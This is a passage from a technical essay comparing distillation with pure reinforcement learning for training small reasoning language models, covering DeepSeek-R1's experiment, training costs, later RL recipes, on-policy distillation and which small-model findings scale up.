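Distillation clearly beat pure RL in the one direct comparison DeepSeek published. The company trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B, a dense base model from Alibaba, by pure RL and fine-tuned another on examples from its own much larger model. The fine-tuned copy scored higher on every benchmark. Other groups have since got better results from pure RL on the same base model, and the best of these closes about half the gap on AIME 2024.

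### The experiment

*DeepSeek-R1* gives the following scores.

| Benchmark | Pure RL | Distilled | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, pass@1 | 47.0 | 72.6 | 25.6 |
| AIME 2024, cons@64 | 60.0 | 83.3 | 23.3 |
| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 94.3 | 2.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0 | 62.1 | 7.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2 | 57.2 | 17.0 |

The distilled model solved nearly 22 of the 30 AIME questions on an average attempt, and the RL model solved about 14. A single attempt by the distilled model was more accurate than a majority vote over 64 attempts by the RL model. Both models solved almost everything on MATH-500, so the gap in accuracy there is small, but the distilled model made about a third fewer mistakes.

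DeepSeek calls the RL model Qwen2.5-32B-Zero in some places and DeepSeek-R1-Zero-Qwen-32B in others. The model's training closely followed R1-Zero's, with 16 responses to each of 32 questions per step, the same KL coefficient and a new reference model every 400 steps. The learning rate was a third lower than R1-Zero's, and the length limit stayed at 32,768 tokens throughout. The run lasted more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, code and science questions, so the model learned from over 5 million of its own responses.

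The RL model's results were respectable for the time. DeepSeek compares the model with QwQ-32B-Preview, Alibaba's reasoning model of the same size, which scored 50.0 on AIME, 90.6 on MATH-500, 54.5 on GPQA Diamond and 41.9 on LiveCodeBench. The RL model scored within three points of it on all four.

### How DeepSeek made the 800,000 examples

DeepSeek says it generated the examples with R1, but most of the reasoning examples came from an intermediate version of the model, taken after R1's first stage of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also used these examples to train R1 itself.

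To make the reasoning examples, DeepSeek had the intermediate model answer each question several times and kept only the correct responses, a method called *rejection sampling*. A program checked the answers where possible, and DeepSeek-V3 compared some of the others with a reference answer. DeepSeek also threw out reasoning that was hard to read because it mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. Some of the general examples come from DeepSeek-V3's fine-tuning data.

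| Subject | Examples | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 |
| STEM | 10,124 | 4,929 |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 |

The whole set comes to about 4.3 billion tokens, and mathematics and code make up more than 90% of them.

Supervised fine-tuning on these examples is simple. The model reads a question and the example response up to some point, then predicts the next token. Training reduces

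loss = −Σₜ log π(oₜ | q, o₁, …, oₜ₋₁),

where q is the question, oₜ is the t-th token of the example, and π is the probability that the model gives it. If the model gives the right token a probability of 25%, that token adds 1.39 to the loss. At 90%, it adds only 0.11. Every token of every example therefore tells the model something about what to write, whereas RL gives one score to a whole response.

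DeepSeek trained on the full set of examples two or three times in batches of 64, which comes to roughly 25,000 to 38,000 updates. The learning rate for the 32-billion-parameter model started at 6 × 10⁻⁵, 30 times the rate in the RL run, and gradually fell to a tenth of its starting value. DeepSeek applied no reinforcement learning afterwards.

### The other distilled models

DeepSeek fine-tuned six models on the same examples.

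| Starting model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |

Distillation helped most where pure RL had struggled. When Zeng and colleagues applied pure RL to Llama-3.1-8B, its AIME score stayed at 0.2%, whereas distillation brought it to 50.4%. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 24.0% with their RL and 55.5% with distillation. They trained on only about 8,000 questions, so a bigger RL effort might have done better, but a 50-point difference for Llama is very large. Unlike RL, distillation doesn't depend on the base model already solving some of the questions.

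Model size still matters after distillation. The distilled 7-billion-parameter model beat the 32-billion-parameter RL model by 8.5 points on AIME but trailed it by 5.9 points on GPQA Diamond and 2.6 on LiveCodeBench. GPQA Diamond tests scientific knowledge as well as reasoning, and the distillation examples contain little science. Distillation seems to have given the smaller model the method of long mathematical reasoning without closing the gap in knowledge.

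The AIME scores also level off among the larger models. The 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6%, close to the 74.0% scored by the version of R1 that generated the reasoning examples. But it trailed that version by 8.6 points on GPQA Diamond and 6.3 on LiveCodeBench.

### From one comparison to a general claim

DeepSeek concludes from the experiment that smaller models trained with its kind of large-scale RL need "enormous computational power" and may still not match distilled ones. This hedged claim is hard to dispute, but readers often remember it as a rule that small models should learn from examples rather than rewards. The experiment's single RL run on one base model is too little evidence for such a rule.

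The two versions also differed in their training data, not just their training method. The distilled model had 395,000 mathematics examples, while the mathematics set that DeepSeek describes for RL has 26,000 questions. These counts can't be compared directly, because DeepSeek could keep several correct responses to each question used for distillation. With four responses per question, for example, the distillation set would cover about 99,000 questions. DeepSeek doesn't say how many different questions it contained.

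Training on more questions probably wouldn't have been enough for the RL run to match distillation. Hu and colleagues trained the same base model on about 129,000 questions and reached 48.1% on AIME, only about one percentage point above DeepSeek's run. But they used a different algorithm and settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of questions.

The teacher is the more important difference. The distilled model learned from a 671-billion-parameter model that had already been through a great deal of RL. The experiment therefore compares what a 32-billion-parameter model can find by itself with what it can copy from a stronger model. A fairer test of fine-tuning as a method would train the base model on correct responses from Qwen2.5-32B-Zero instead of R1. If that model also did well, fine-tuning itself would explain some of the distilled model's success, but if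 it did badly, nearly all of that success would be due to the teacher.

DeepSeek also left out distillation followed by RL, the combination a developer would most want to try. It says adding RL "could substantially boost model performance" but leaves this to other researchers because it wanted to show what distillation could do alone. It did apply RL to the distilled 7-billion-parameter model to test the language-consistency reward, but that experiment compared two versions of the reward, and DeepSeek gives no table of scores before and after RL.

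### What distillation costs with and without the teacher

DeepSeek calls distillation "economical", which is true for anyone who already has a teacher model. The company doesn't report the cost of either 32-billion-parameter model, but both can be roughly estimated from its other figures.

R1-Zero took 101,000 GPU-hours to train for 10,400 steps, with 37 billion active parameters. The RL run on Qwen2.5-32B used the same number of responses per step and 32 billion parameters. If GPU-hours rise in proportion to parameters and steps, 10,000 steps of the Qwen run would take about 84,000 GPU-hours. The real figure could easily be half that, since shorter responses take less compute and a dense model is simpler to run.

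Fine-tuning takes far less compute. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so two or three passes over 4.3 billion tokens would take about 1.7 to 2.5 × 10²¹ operations. A chip that sustains 400 trillion operations per second would need about 1,100 to 1,700 hours. DeepSeek reports that creating its fine-tuning data took 5,000 GPU-hours.

| What the total includes | Approximate GPU-hours |
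|---|---|
| Pure RL on the 32B model | 84,000 |
| Fine-tuning on existing examples | 1,100–1,700 |
| Generating the examples and fine-tuning | 6,000–7,000 |
| Training R1-Zero and R1, generating the examples and fine-tuning | 149,000 |

On these estimates, distillation costs less than a tenth as much as RL for someone who can download R1, but nearly twice as much for someone who has to train the teacher first. The same teacher can be used for many students, however, and each extra student costs very little. Distillation therefore becomes cheaper overall from the second student onwards, and DeepSeek made six. If a better RL recipe needed only half as many steps, distillation would become cheaper from the fourth student instead.

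These totals leave out pre-training. Both routes need Qwen2.5-32B, so its pre-training doesn't affect the comparison, but only distillation needs DeepSeek-V3-Base. DeepSeek used 2.788 million GPU-hours to train V3, enough for more than 30 of these RL runs. It built V3 for its own sake, not just to teach a 32-billion-parameter model, so whether to count that compute depends on who is choosing between the routes. A university group can use the existing teacher and leave its training out of the total, but a company trying to build the strongest model in the world can't assume that a stronger teacher exists.

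### Better RL on the same base model

Pure RL can take Qwen2.5-32B well above DeepSeek's 47.0%. ByteDance published two better results within three months.

| Run | Algorithm | Updates | Responses learned from | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | GRPO | Over 10,000 | Over 5.1 million | 47.0 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | PPO | 1,200 | 9.8 million | 48.1 |
| DAPO | Modified GRPO | About 5,000 | About 2.6 million | 50 |
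| VAPO | Modified PPO | 5,000 | About 2.6 million | 60.4 |

DeepSeek's distilled model scored 25.6 points higher than its RL model. Open-Reasoner-Zero closes about 4% of that gap, DAPO 12% and VAPO 52%, which leaves VAPO 12.2 points behind the distilled model.

Comparing runs by their number of training steps can be misleading, because runs differ in how many responses they use per step. Hu and colleagues, who trained Open-Reasoner-Zero, say they needed only a tenth of DeepSeek's steps. But each step used 16 times as many responses, so their model generated almost twice as many in total, and generating responses takes a large part of the compute. The ByteDance runs used 512 responses per step, as DeepSeek did, so their fewer steps also meant fewer training responses.

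The first ByteDance result is also a reason not to judge RL by one run. In *DAPO* (2025), Yu, Zhang and colleagues began with ordinary GRPO and reached only 30%, 17 points below DeepSeek. They suspected that DeepSeek had omitted important details from its report. They then changed the recipe one piece at a time.

| Recipe | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 30 |
| Ignore responses that hit the length limit | 36 |
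| Raise the upper clipping limit | 38 |
| Add a gradual penalty for very long responses | 41 |
| Give every token equal weight | 42 |
| Replace questions that teach nothing | 50 |

Each row includes the changes from the rows above it. The size of each gain depends partly on this order, so the table doesn't rank the changes by importance.

Ignoring responses that hit the limit helped because training no longer penalized good reasoning for being cut off. The gradual penalty, added later, discouraged long responses before they reached the limit. It began at 16,384 tokens and grew up to the limit of 20,480.

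The last change discards questions on which all 16 responses are right or all 16 are wrong, and samples others until the batch is full. Without this change, such questions take up more of each batch as the model improves. The additional sampling requires extra responses, which are not included in the 2.6 million in the table above. But the model reached the same accuracy in fewer updates, and the total training time hardly changed.

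The ByteDance team raised the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28, still far below the 10 that DeepSeek used in R1's first RL stage. DeepSeek's higher limit may be one of the details the team was missing. The team also trained only on mathematics, using 17,000 problems it had rewritten to have whole-number answers, whereas DeepSeek included code and science. We can't tell how much of the initial 17-point difference came from clipping rather than the questions or other settings.

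*VAPO* (2025), by Yue, Yuan and colleagues at ByteDance, returned to PPO. Ordinary PPO scored 5%, because its value model failed to learn properly and the model began answering with hardly any reasoning. With all seven of the team's changes, it scored 60.4%. The team also removed the changes one at a time to measure the effect of each.

The largest losses came from changes that helped the value model. Without a period of training the value model before the main run, the score fell to 11%. Without separate λ settings for the value model and the policy, it fell to 33%. The recipe uses λ = 1 for the value model, so that the final reward reaches every token at full strength. For the policy, it adjusts λ to the length of the response:

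λ = 1 − 1/(0.05 × length).

A 1,000-token response gets λ = 0.98, and a 10,000-token response gets 0.998. Going back to a fixed λ for the policy lowered the score to 45%.

The result seems repeatable, since three separate runs of VAPO peaked between 60% and 61% and none crashed. Those peaks slightly overstate performance, because the model is chosen by its highest score on AIME, the same test used to evaluate it. This bias couldn't explain a 13-point lead over DeepSeek.

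Published pure RL runs on the same base model have scored anywhere from 5% to 60.4% on AIME 2024. Results depend so much on the recipe that we can't infer the limit of RL at this size from DeepSeek's run. DeepSeek's distilled score isn't a limit either, since DeepSeek hadn't tried to tune the distilled model in the same way or add RL. Better RL has also been shown mainly in mathematics. The ByteDance teams report only AIME, so we can't tell from their results whether RL could close the 17-point gap in programming.

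### On-policy distillation

Distillation has changed since R1. DeepSeek's student models learned from text that another model had written, which researchers call *off-policy distillation*. In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes its own responses, and the teacher computes the probability it would have given each token. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

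At each position, the usual measure of disagreement is the *reverse KL divergence*:

D = Σᵥ s(v) × log(s(v)/t(v)),

where the sum runs over every possible next token v, s(v) is the student's probability for that token, and t(v) is the teacher's.

Suppose the student is answering the earlier question about the first twelve odd numbers. It has written "1 + 3 =" and gives "5" a probability of 60% and "4" a probability of 40%. The teacher gives "5" a probability of 1% and "4" a probability of 99%. The divergence at this position is 0.6 × log(0.6/0.01) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.99), or about 2.1. Where the two models agree, it is zero. The student therefore gets a strong correction at the token where it is about to go wrong. GRPO would instead score the final answer and, if it was wrong, give every token in the response the same negative advantage.

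On-policy distillation also fixes a weakness of learning from finished examples. A student trained only on the teacher's text has little practice at continuing from its own mistakes, so when it makes one in use, it is in a situation that its training didn't cover. Training on the student's own outputs covers those situations, provided that the teacher can recover from the mistakes.

Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares distillation directly with RL. Both training runs started from the same 8-billion-parameter model, which had already been through off-policy distillation.

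| Training | AIME 2024, pass@1 | AIME 2024, pass@64 | Extra GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy distillation only | 55.0 | 90.0 | – |
| Then RL | 67.6 | 90.0 | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 93.3 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation scored higher than RL on all six benchmarks in the comparison and took about a tenth of the GPU-hours. As with DeepSeek's figures, the GPU-hours don't include training the teacher.

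The RL result also fills a gap that DeepSeek left. RL added 12.6 points to a model already trained by distillation, so the two methods can be combined, and DeepSeek was right to expect a substantial boost from doing so.

RL raised pass@1 but left pass@64 unchanged, the same pattern Yue and colleagues found when they compared RL models with their base models. On-policy distillation raised pass@64 from 27 questions to 28. One extra question could be luck, and with 27 already solved there was little room to improve. The result is weak evidence that a teacher can supply solutions a student would rarely find.

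*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains the speed in terms of information. A right-or-wrong reward contains at most one bit, however long the response is, while the information in a teacher's feedback grows with the number of tokens. By this measure, the 5 million or so accuracy rewards in DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter run contained at most about 640 kilobytes of information, if every reward was either right or wrong. The argument explains why a teacher helps so much, but it overstates the difference. Most tokens in a solution are easy to predict, so the teacher's feedback on them adds almost nothing. A reward also shows whether the answer is actually correct, which the teacher's feedback may not.

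Developers now often use both kinds of distillation to train small models. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), on Alibaba's models for text and images, describes the same two phases for its lightweight models. *Bridging Reasoning Trajectories in On-Policy Distillation via Near-Future Guidance* (2026) follows a similar plan on a smaller scale. A 4-billion-parameter student first learns from 20,000 solutions written by a 30-billion-parameter teacher. It then writes four responses to each of 50,000 further questions, and the teacher's probabilities guide the updates. These 200,000 responses are about 4% of the number in DeepSeek's RL run.

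A practical drawback of on-policy distillation is that it needs the teacher's probabilities for words the student chose, not just text the teacher wrote. A developer can usually get those probabilities only from a model whose weights it has. The method is also simplest when both models divide text into the same tokens, which may be one reason these experiments pair one Qwen model with another.

### Cheapest, best or beyond the teacher

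Distillation is the better way to get a good small model at the lowest cost, if a suitable teacher is available. DeepSeek's and Alibaba's experiments both support this, and later RL results don't weaken the conclusion. VAPO used about 2.6 million training responses and still scored 12 points lower than the distilled model. Pure RL makes more sense when there is no suitable teacher, when a licence forbids training on the teacher's outputs, or when the purpose is to study what RL does by itself.

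DeepSeek's comparison is little help in deciding how to get the highest final score, because it stops after one stage of training. Alibaba's results suggest starting with distillation and then continuing with another method. R1's own development suggests the same. After DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on the 800,000 examples, the model scored 78.1% on AIME and had a Codeforces rating of 1746. The final stage of RL raised these to 79.8% and 2029. The AIME gain is too small to mean much, but the gain in competitive programming is large. However, that model has 671 billion parameters, and a small one might not gain as much.

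It is harder to judge whether a student can surpass its teacher, but DeepSeek's own figures show that imitation alone can achieve this to some extent. The intermediate version of R1 that wrote the reasoning examples scored 74.0% on AIME and 73.9% on CNMO 2024. V3-Base, fine-tuned on those examples and the general ones, scored 78.1% and 77.3%. Rejection sampling is a likely reason, because the student learned only from the teacher's successes.

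This kind of improvement is limited because rejection sampling gives the student no examples of problems the teacher never solves. A developer could let the improved student write the next set of examples, keep the correct ones and train again, but that is already a simple form of reinforcement learning. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) tries a different approach for students with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. It compares the teacher with a reference model, such as the teacher before its own reinforcement learning, and trains the student to go past the teacher in the direction in which the teacher differs from the reference model.

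DeepSeek also concludes from the experiment that going beyond "the boundaries of human intelligence" may still require stronger base models and more RL, and it doesn't claim that distillation can replace RL at the frontier. R1-Zero illustrates why. It had no teacher, yet it scored 77.9% on AIME and 88.1% on CNMO, higher on both than the version of R1 that taught the smaller models. DeepSeek used the weaker but more readable model to generate the training examples, and it hasn't reported what a small model would learn from R1-Zero's raw reasoning.

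## Which findings from small models carry over to large runs?

Most of what researchers believe about RLVR comes from models with 32 billion parameters or fewer. The table lists five findings from such models. "Untested" means there is no known comparison in models with more than about 100 billion parameters.

| Finding | Largest model compared | What DeepSeek's documents add | Status at scale |
|---|---|---|---|
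| Random or wrong rewards can raise scores | 32B | Nothing direct | Untested |
| Outputs lose diversity during training | 32B | R1-Zero's answers still varied at the end | Untested, but total collapse contradicted |
| Removing the KL term helps | 7B | R1-Zero kept a weak KL term | Untested, though large runs work without it |
| Loosening the clip helps | 32B | DeepSeek says that a low limit hurts | Supported, without published scores |
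| Very few training questions can be enough | 7B | R1-Zero used at least 80,000 | Untested |

### Random and wrong rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and replaced the usual reward with much worse ones. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training. After 300 steps, some of the worse rewards had raised its score almost as much as the usual reward did.

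| What earned the reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The right answer | 29.1 |
| The most common of 64 earlier answers | 27.1 |
| A known wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the model must already have had whatever produced the gain. One candidate is its habit of writing Python code mid-solution and guessing what the code would output. Before training, 65% of the model's responses did this, and those responses were right 60.9% of the time, against 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of responses with code to 95.6%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, that increase would have raised the overall score to about 59%, accounting for nearly half the gain.

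The effect of replacing true rewards with substitutes depended heavily on the model. Shao and colleagues tested ten models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and random or wrong rewards almost never helped the Llama and OLMo models. The effect also depended on the test. Random and wrong rewards each added 10.2 points to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024. On AIME 2025, which is newer than the model, the substitutes changed its score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

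Random rewards can favour a model's common behaviours, even though they should strengthen any behaviour as often as they weaken it. Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, which removes the incentive to raise a token's probability beyond a set multiple of its previous value. With the usual ε of 0.2, a token at 80% can rise to 96% before reaching that limit, while a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%, so common behaviours have more room to grow. When the team turned clipping off, the gains depended on chance.

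Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found nearly the reverse. In their runs on the same model, clipping affected no more than 0.2% of tokens, and random rewards often worked better without it. They also got gains from random rewards on a distilled Llama model with 8 billion parameters and on QwQ-32B, the largest model in this debate. Their explanation is that random rewards do less damage to a strong model. If n of 16 responses are right, the average loss of useful signal is

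n × (16 − n) / 16,

which is 4 when half the responses are right and 1.75 when 14 are. But this is exactly the signal that true rewards would have supplied, so on average random rewards destroy all of it at every level of strength. The formula can explain why strong models train more steadily on random rewards. It doesn't explain why they improve.

Another possibility is that the model had memorised test questions, as *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues the same from changes inside the model. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, Qwen2.5-Math-7B can complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of the text, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The review treats the question as open because the experiments used different prompts, clipping and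 models.

The gains may also be smaller than they look. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu point out that a model trained by reinforcement learning should at least beat the same model with a better prompt. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a blog post on the paper, estimates that a fairer baseline would cut the gain from random rewards to about 5 points and the gain from true rewards to about 15.

DeepSeek never reported training V3-Base on random rewards, and the rival explanations predict different results. If clipping is responsible, the effect should have been small in R1-Zero, provided that its clip was as loose as R1's. With ε = 10, any token with a probability above about 9% can rise to 100% without being clipped, so common tokens lose their advantage. If the model's strength is responsible, V3-Base would probably have gained on easy questions and struggled on AIME, where it started at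 15.6%. We also can't assume that V3-Base would respond as another model did. *Probe with Participation Trophies* trained two checkpoints of OLMo 2 on identical responses with identical random rewards, and one changed much more than the other.

It seems very unlikely that random rewards could have produced most of R1-Zero's 62-point gain on AIME, given how little they improve scores on hard or new questions. They might account for some of the early rise. Testing this would be fairly cheap, since 300 steps at the run's average cost take about 2,900 GPU-hours, or $6,000.

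### Loss of diversity

Reinforcement learning makes successful responses more likely, so a model's responses to the same question tend to become more alike. Researchers measure this with *entropy*. For a single token, it is

H = −Σᵥ p(v) × log p(v),

where p(v) is the probability of token v. If the model gives four tokens 25% each, H is 1.39. If it gives one of them 97% and the others 1% each, H is 0.17.

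In an *entropy collapse*, entropy falls to a very low level and stays there. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) traces the fall mainly to tokens with positive advantages, which is expected because training makes those tokens more likely. The collapse is a particular problem for GRPO because the model learns nothing from a group of identical answers.

Simple remedies for entropy collapse work poorly. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) reports that sampling at a higher temperature delays the collapse without preventing it. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that a fixed entropy bonus isn't enough either. Many developers instead raise the upper clipping limit, as the DAPO team did on a 32-billion-parameter model, so that the probabilities of rare tokens can increase more.

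Low entropy isn't always bad, though. In Chen and colleagues' random-reward experiments, entropy fell with clipping and rose without it, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B could improve either way.

DeepSeek did not publish an entropy graph for R1-Zero, but the model's final scores rule out a complete entropy collapse. If R1-Zero gave the same answer to a question every time, its majority-vote score would equal its single-attempt score, but it was almost 9 points higher. R1-Zero was also still learning after 8,000 steps, which requires groups with both right and wrong responses. Diversity could still have fallen a lot, which is one reason the missing pass@k curve matters. Anyone with the hardware could measure the entropy of V3-Base and R1-Zero on the same questions.

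### The KL term and the clip

Researchers disagree about whether to keep the KL term, which penalizes the model for drifting from a reference model. In experiments by Yue and colleagues, the term lowered pass@128 without improving single-attempt accuracy. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* describes an argument that keeping the term preserves entropy and stops the model from overfitting to misleading rewards.

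R1-Zero doesn't show whether large runs should include a KL term, because DeepSeek used a weak one and kept replacing the reference model. Other large runs have dropped the term entirely. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, a large study by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, leaves it out and cites the reports on Magistral and MiniMax-M1 as precedents. MiniMax-M1 has 456 billion parameters, so a large model can train without a KL term. Finding out whether it trains better that way would take a second run with the term included.

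*DeepSeek-R1* is more direct about clipping, warning that a low limit hurts performance and a high one risks instability. This agrees with the small-model finding. The warning accompanies the description of R1's first reinforcement-learning stage, which trained the full 671-billion-parameter model, and DeepSeek had a strong practical reason to get the setting right. But DeepSeek doesn't give the other values it tried or their scores, and it may have tried them on smaller models.

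Training without clipping can become unstable. When Chen and colleagues trained the distilled Llama model this way on random rewards, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps. Around step 150, the updates became enormous and the score crashed.

### One training question

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single question, and its MATH-500 score rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 questions, including that one, gave the same score. Training on two questions gave 74.8%.

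The question was fairly simple. It asks for the speed of a wind that exerts a certain pressure on a sail, and the last step is to find the cube root of 2,048. The reference answer is 12.8, but the correct value is about 12.7. The untrained model already wrote 12.7 or 12.70 in 57.8% of its attempts and 12.8 in 6.3%.

Each step used 128 copies of the question with 8 responses to each, or 1,024 responses in all. Training accuracy on the question approached 100% within 100 steps, yet scores on other questions kept improving for well over a thousand more. The model could keep learning because, even at 99% accuracy, about 8% of the groups contain an error, so around 10 of the 128 groups in each step still provide a training signal. The training also included a bonus for entropy, which kept the responses varied. After about 1,400 steps, or 1.4 million responses, the model began surrounding the correct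 calculation on the training question with multilingual gibberish, but its answers to test questions stayed readable.

A model can't learn much mathematics from a single question, so most of the gain must come from ability it already had. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain came from fixing the answer format. They also found that the entropy bonus alone, with no reward, raised the score by 27.4 points.

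The method worked on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an instruction-tuned Llama model with 3 billion parameters, and a small distilled model. When Shao and colleagues tried it on a wider range of models, it worked consistently on Qwen models but often failed on others. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) extends the idea with a question designed to combine several subjects, and reports gains in physics, chemistry and biology.

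By contrast, R1-Zero trained on at least 80,000 reasoning questions, and DeepSeek doesn't report a run with fewer. The best hint about larger models comes from the Qwen2.5 runs on 8,000 and 129,000 questions. Only the 32-billion-parameter model did clearly better with the larger set. Perhaps a handful of questions is enough to bring out what a model can already do, and a large model has more to gain from training on more. But the runs on the larger set also used more computation, so this is only a guess.

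### Predicting a long run from its beginning

Testing small-model findings one by one is slow. It would be more useful to have a formula that predicts a large run from a cheap one. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for one. They measured a model's accuracy on 1,000 questions held out from training, with 16 attempts at each, and fitted this curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)ᴮ).

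C is the reinforcement-learning compute, and R(C) is the accuracy it produces. R₀ is the starting accuracy, and A is the ceiling that accuracy approaches as compute grows. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

"The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs" fitted a curve of performance against compute to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on an 8-billion-parameter model, then extended it to 100,000. The later results followed the prediction closely. For Llama-4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters and about 109 billion in total, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results up to 45,000. Three repeats of a shorter run on the smaller model gave estimated performance ceilings within about 0.02 of each other.

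These are good results, but each forecast extends only to two or three times the compute already used, for a model already in training. The formula holds the model and the data fixed, so the curve for the 8-billion-parameter model could not have predicted Scout's much higher ceiling. The held-out questions also came from the same collection as the training questions. Both models had been through supervised fine-tuning, so neither run was pure RL.

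The early part of a curve can also fit more than one formula. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* compares the saturating curve with a simpler one, in which each doubling of compute adds the same amount:

R(C) = R₀ + B × log(C/C_ref),

where C_ref is a reference amount of compute. Both fit the data extremely well. An invented example shows how they can agree early and then come apart. The saturating curve here starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60%, reaches its midpoint at 4,000 hours and has B = 2.

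| GPU-hours | Saturating curve | Equal gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 28% | 28% |
| 4,000 | 40% | 40% |
| 8,000 | 52% | 52% |
| 16,000 | 58% | 64% |
| 32,000 | 59% | 76% |

Someone who stopped at 8,000 hours would have no way to choose between them. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* finds that the plateau usually appears only after more training than most research groups can afford. Its predictions were reliable up to twice the compute in mathematics, but less reliable in coding and planning.

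Khatri and colleagues also show that short experiments can mislead, because a method that leads early can lose later. Allowing responses of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed learning at first but raised the ceiling on performance, and so did using larger batches. A group with a small budget would have rejected both changes. Other choices, including how to average over tokens (the source of the suspected length bias), mostly affected how fast the model learned and had little effect on its final performance.

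Computing the final token probabilities at higher numerical precision raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in an early version of their recipe. In the finished recipe, it still helped Scout but made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, so a developer who tested only that model might reasonably have dropped it.

The same curve would be hard to apply to R1-Zero, because a forecast from the first half of the run could not have accounted for the later doubling of the length limit.

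Few controlled experiments vary model size. *Ring-Zero* is the main one with large models. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) follows small models, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, through pre-training and post-training on chess, where a program can check every move. It fills a gap, because the usual formulas for reinforcement learning take the pre-trained model as given, but chess is very different from R1-Zero's mix of subjects. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that the best model size, batch size and learning rate all change predictably with compute. If that holds for RLVR, it is a mistake to copy a small run's settings into a large one or to judge a large model by how it performs with them.

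### When tokens change experts

Some problems barely arise in the small dense models that academics usually train. One occurs in mixture-of-experts models, where an update can change which sub-networks, or *experts*, process a token. In *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025), Zheng, Liu and colleagues at Alibaba measured this on a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active. Each update changed roughly 10% of the experts chosen for the same response.

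If a token now passes through different experts, the probability ratio that GRPO calculates for it can jump for reasons that have little to do with what the model learned. In Alibaba's experiments, ordinary GRPO failed to train the model properly.

The team's first solution was *routing replay*. The software records which experts processed each token when the model wrote the response, then forces the updated model to use the same experts when calculating the ratio. This works, but it takes extra memory and communication and can stop the model from using better routes.

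Their second solution, GSPO, replaces the separate ratios with one for the whole response:

s = (π_new(response) / π_old(response))^(1/length).

GSPO's sequence ratio, s, is the geometric mean of the token ratios. Suppose 10% of the tokens in a response change experts, and half of those become three times as likely and the other half a third as likely. GRPO would weight these tokens by 3 and 0.33. In GSPO, the changes cancel and s stays at 1. *Rethinking GSPO* (2025) attributes GSPO's ability to work without routing replay to this averaging.

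The exponent also keeps s from becoming extreme for long responses. In the earlier example of a 10,000-token response that became about 22,000 times as likely, s is only 1.001. GSPO therefore needs a very narrow clipping range, which Zheng and colleagues set from 0.0003 below 1 to 0.0004 above it. This discards about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO's clipping does, but the model still learned faster than it did under GRPO with routing replay.

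Zheng and colleagues call GRPO's objective "ill-posed" and say it risks irreversible collapse in very large models. R1-Zero is some evidence against the strong form of this claim. It is more than 20 times the size of Alibaba's test model, and DeepSeek took it through 10,400 updates with GRPO. DeepSeek also made 16 updates from each set of responses, where Alibaba made four, so the model could change more before the responses were replaced.

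The problem may still have occurred, because DeepSeek's undescribed stabilising work may have included something like routing replay. The loose clip would have done little to help, because it lets most large ratios through. The printed objective uses a ratio for the whole response, as GSPO does, but without the exponent.

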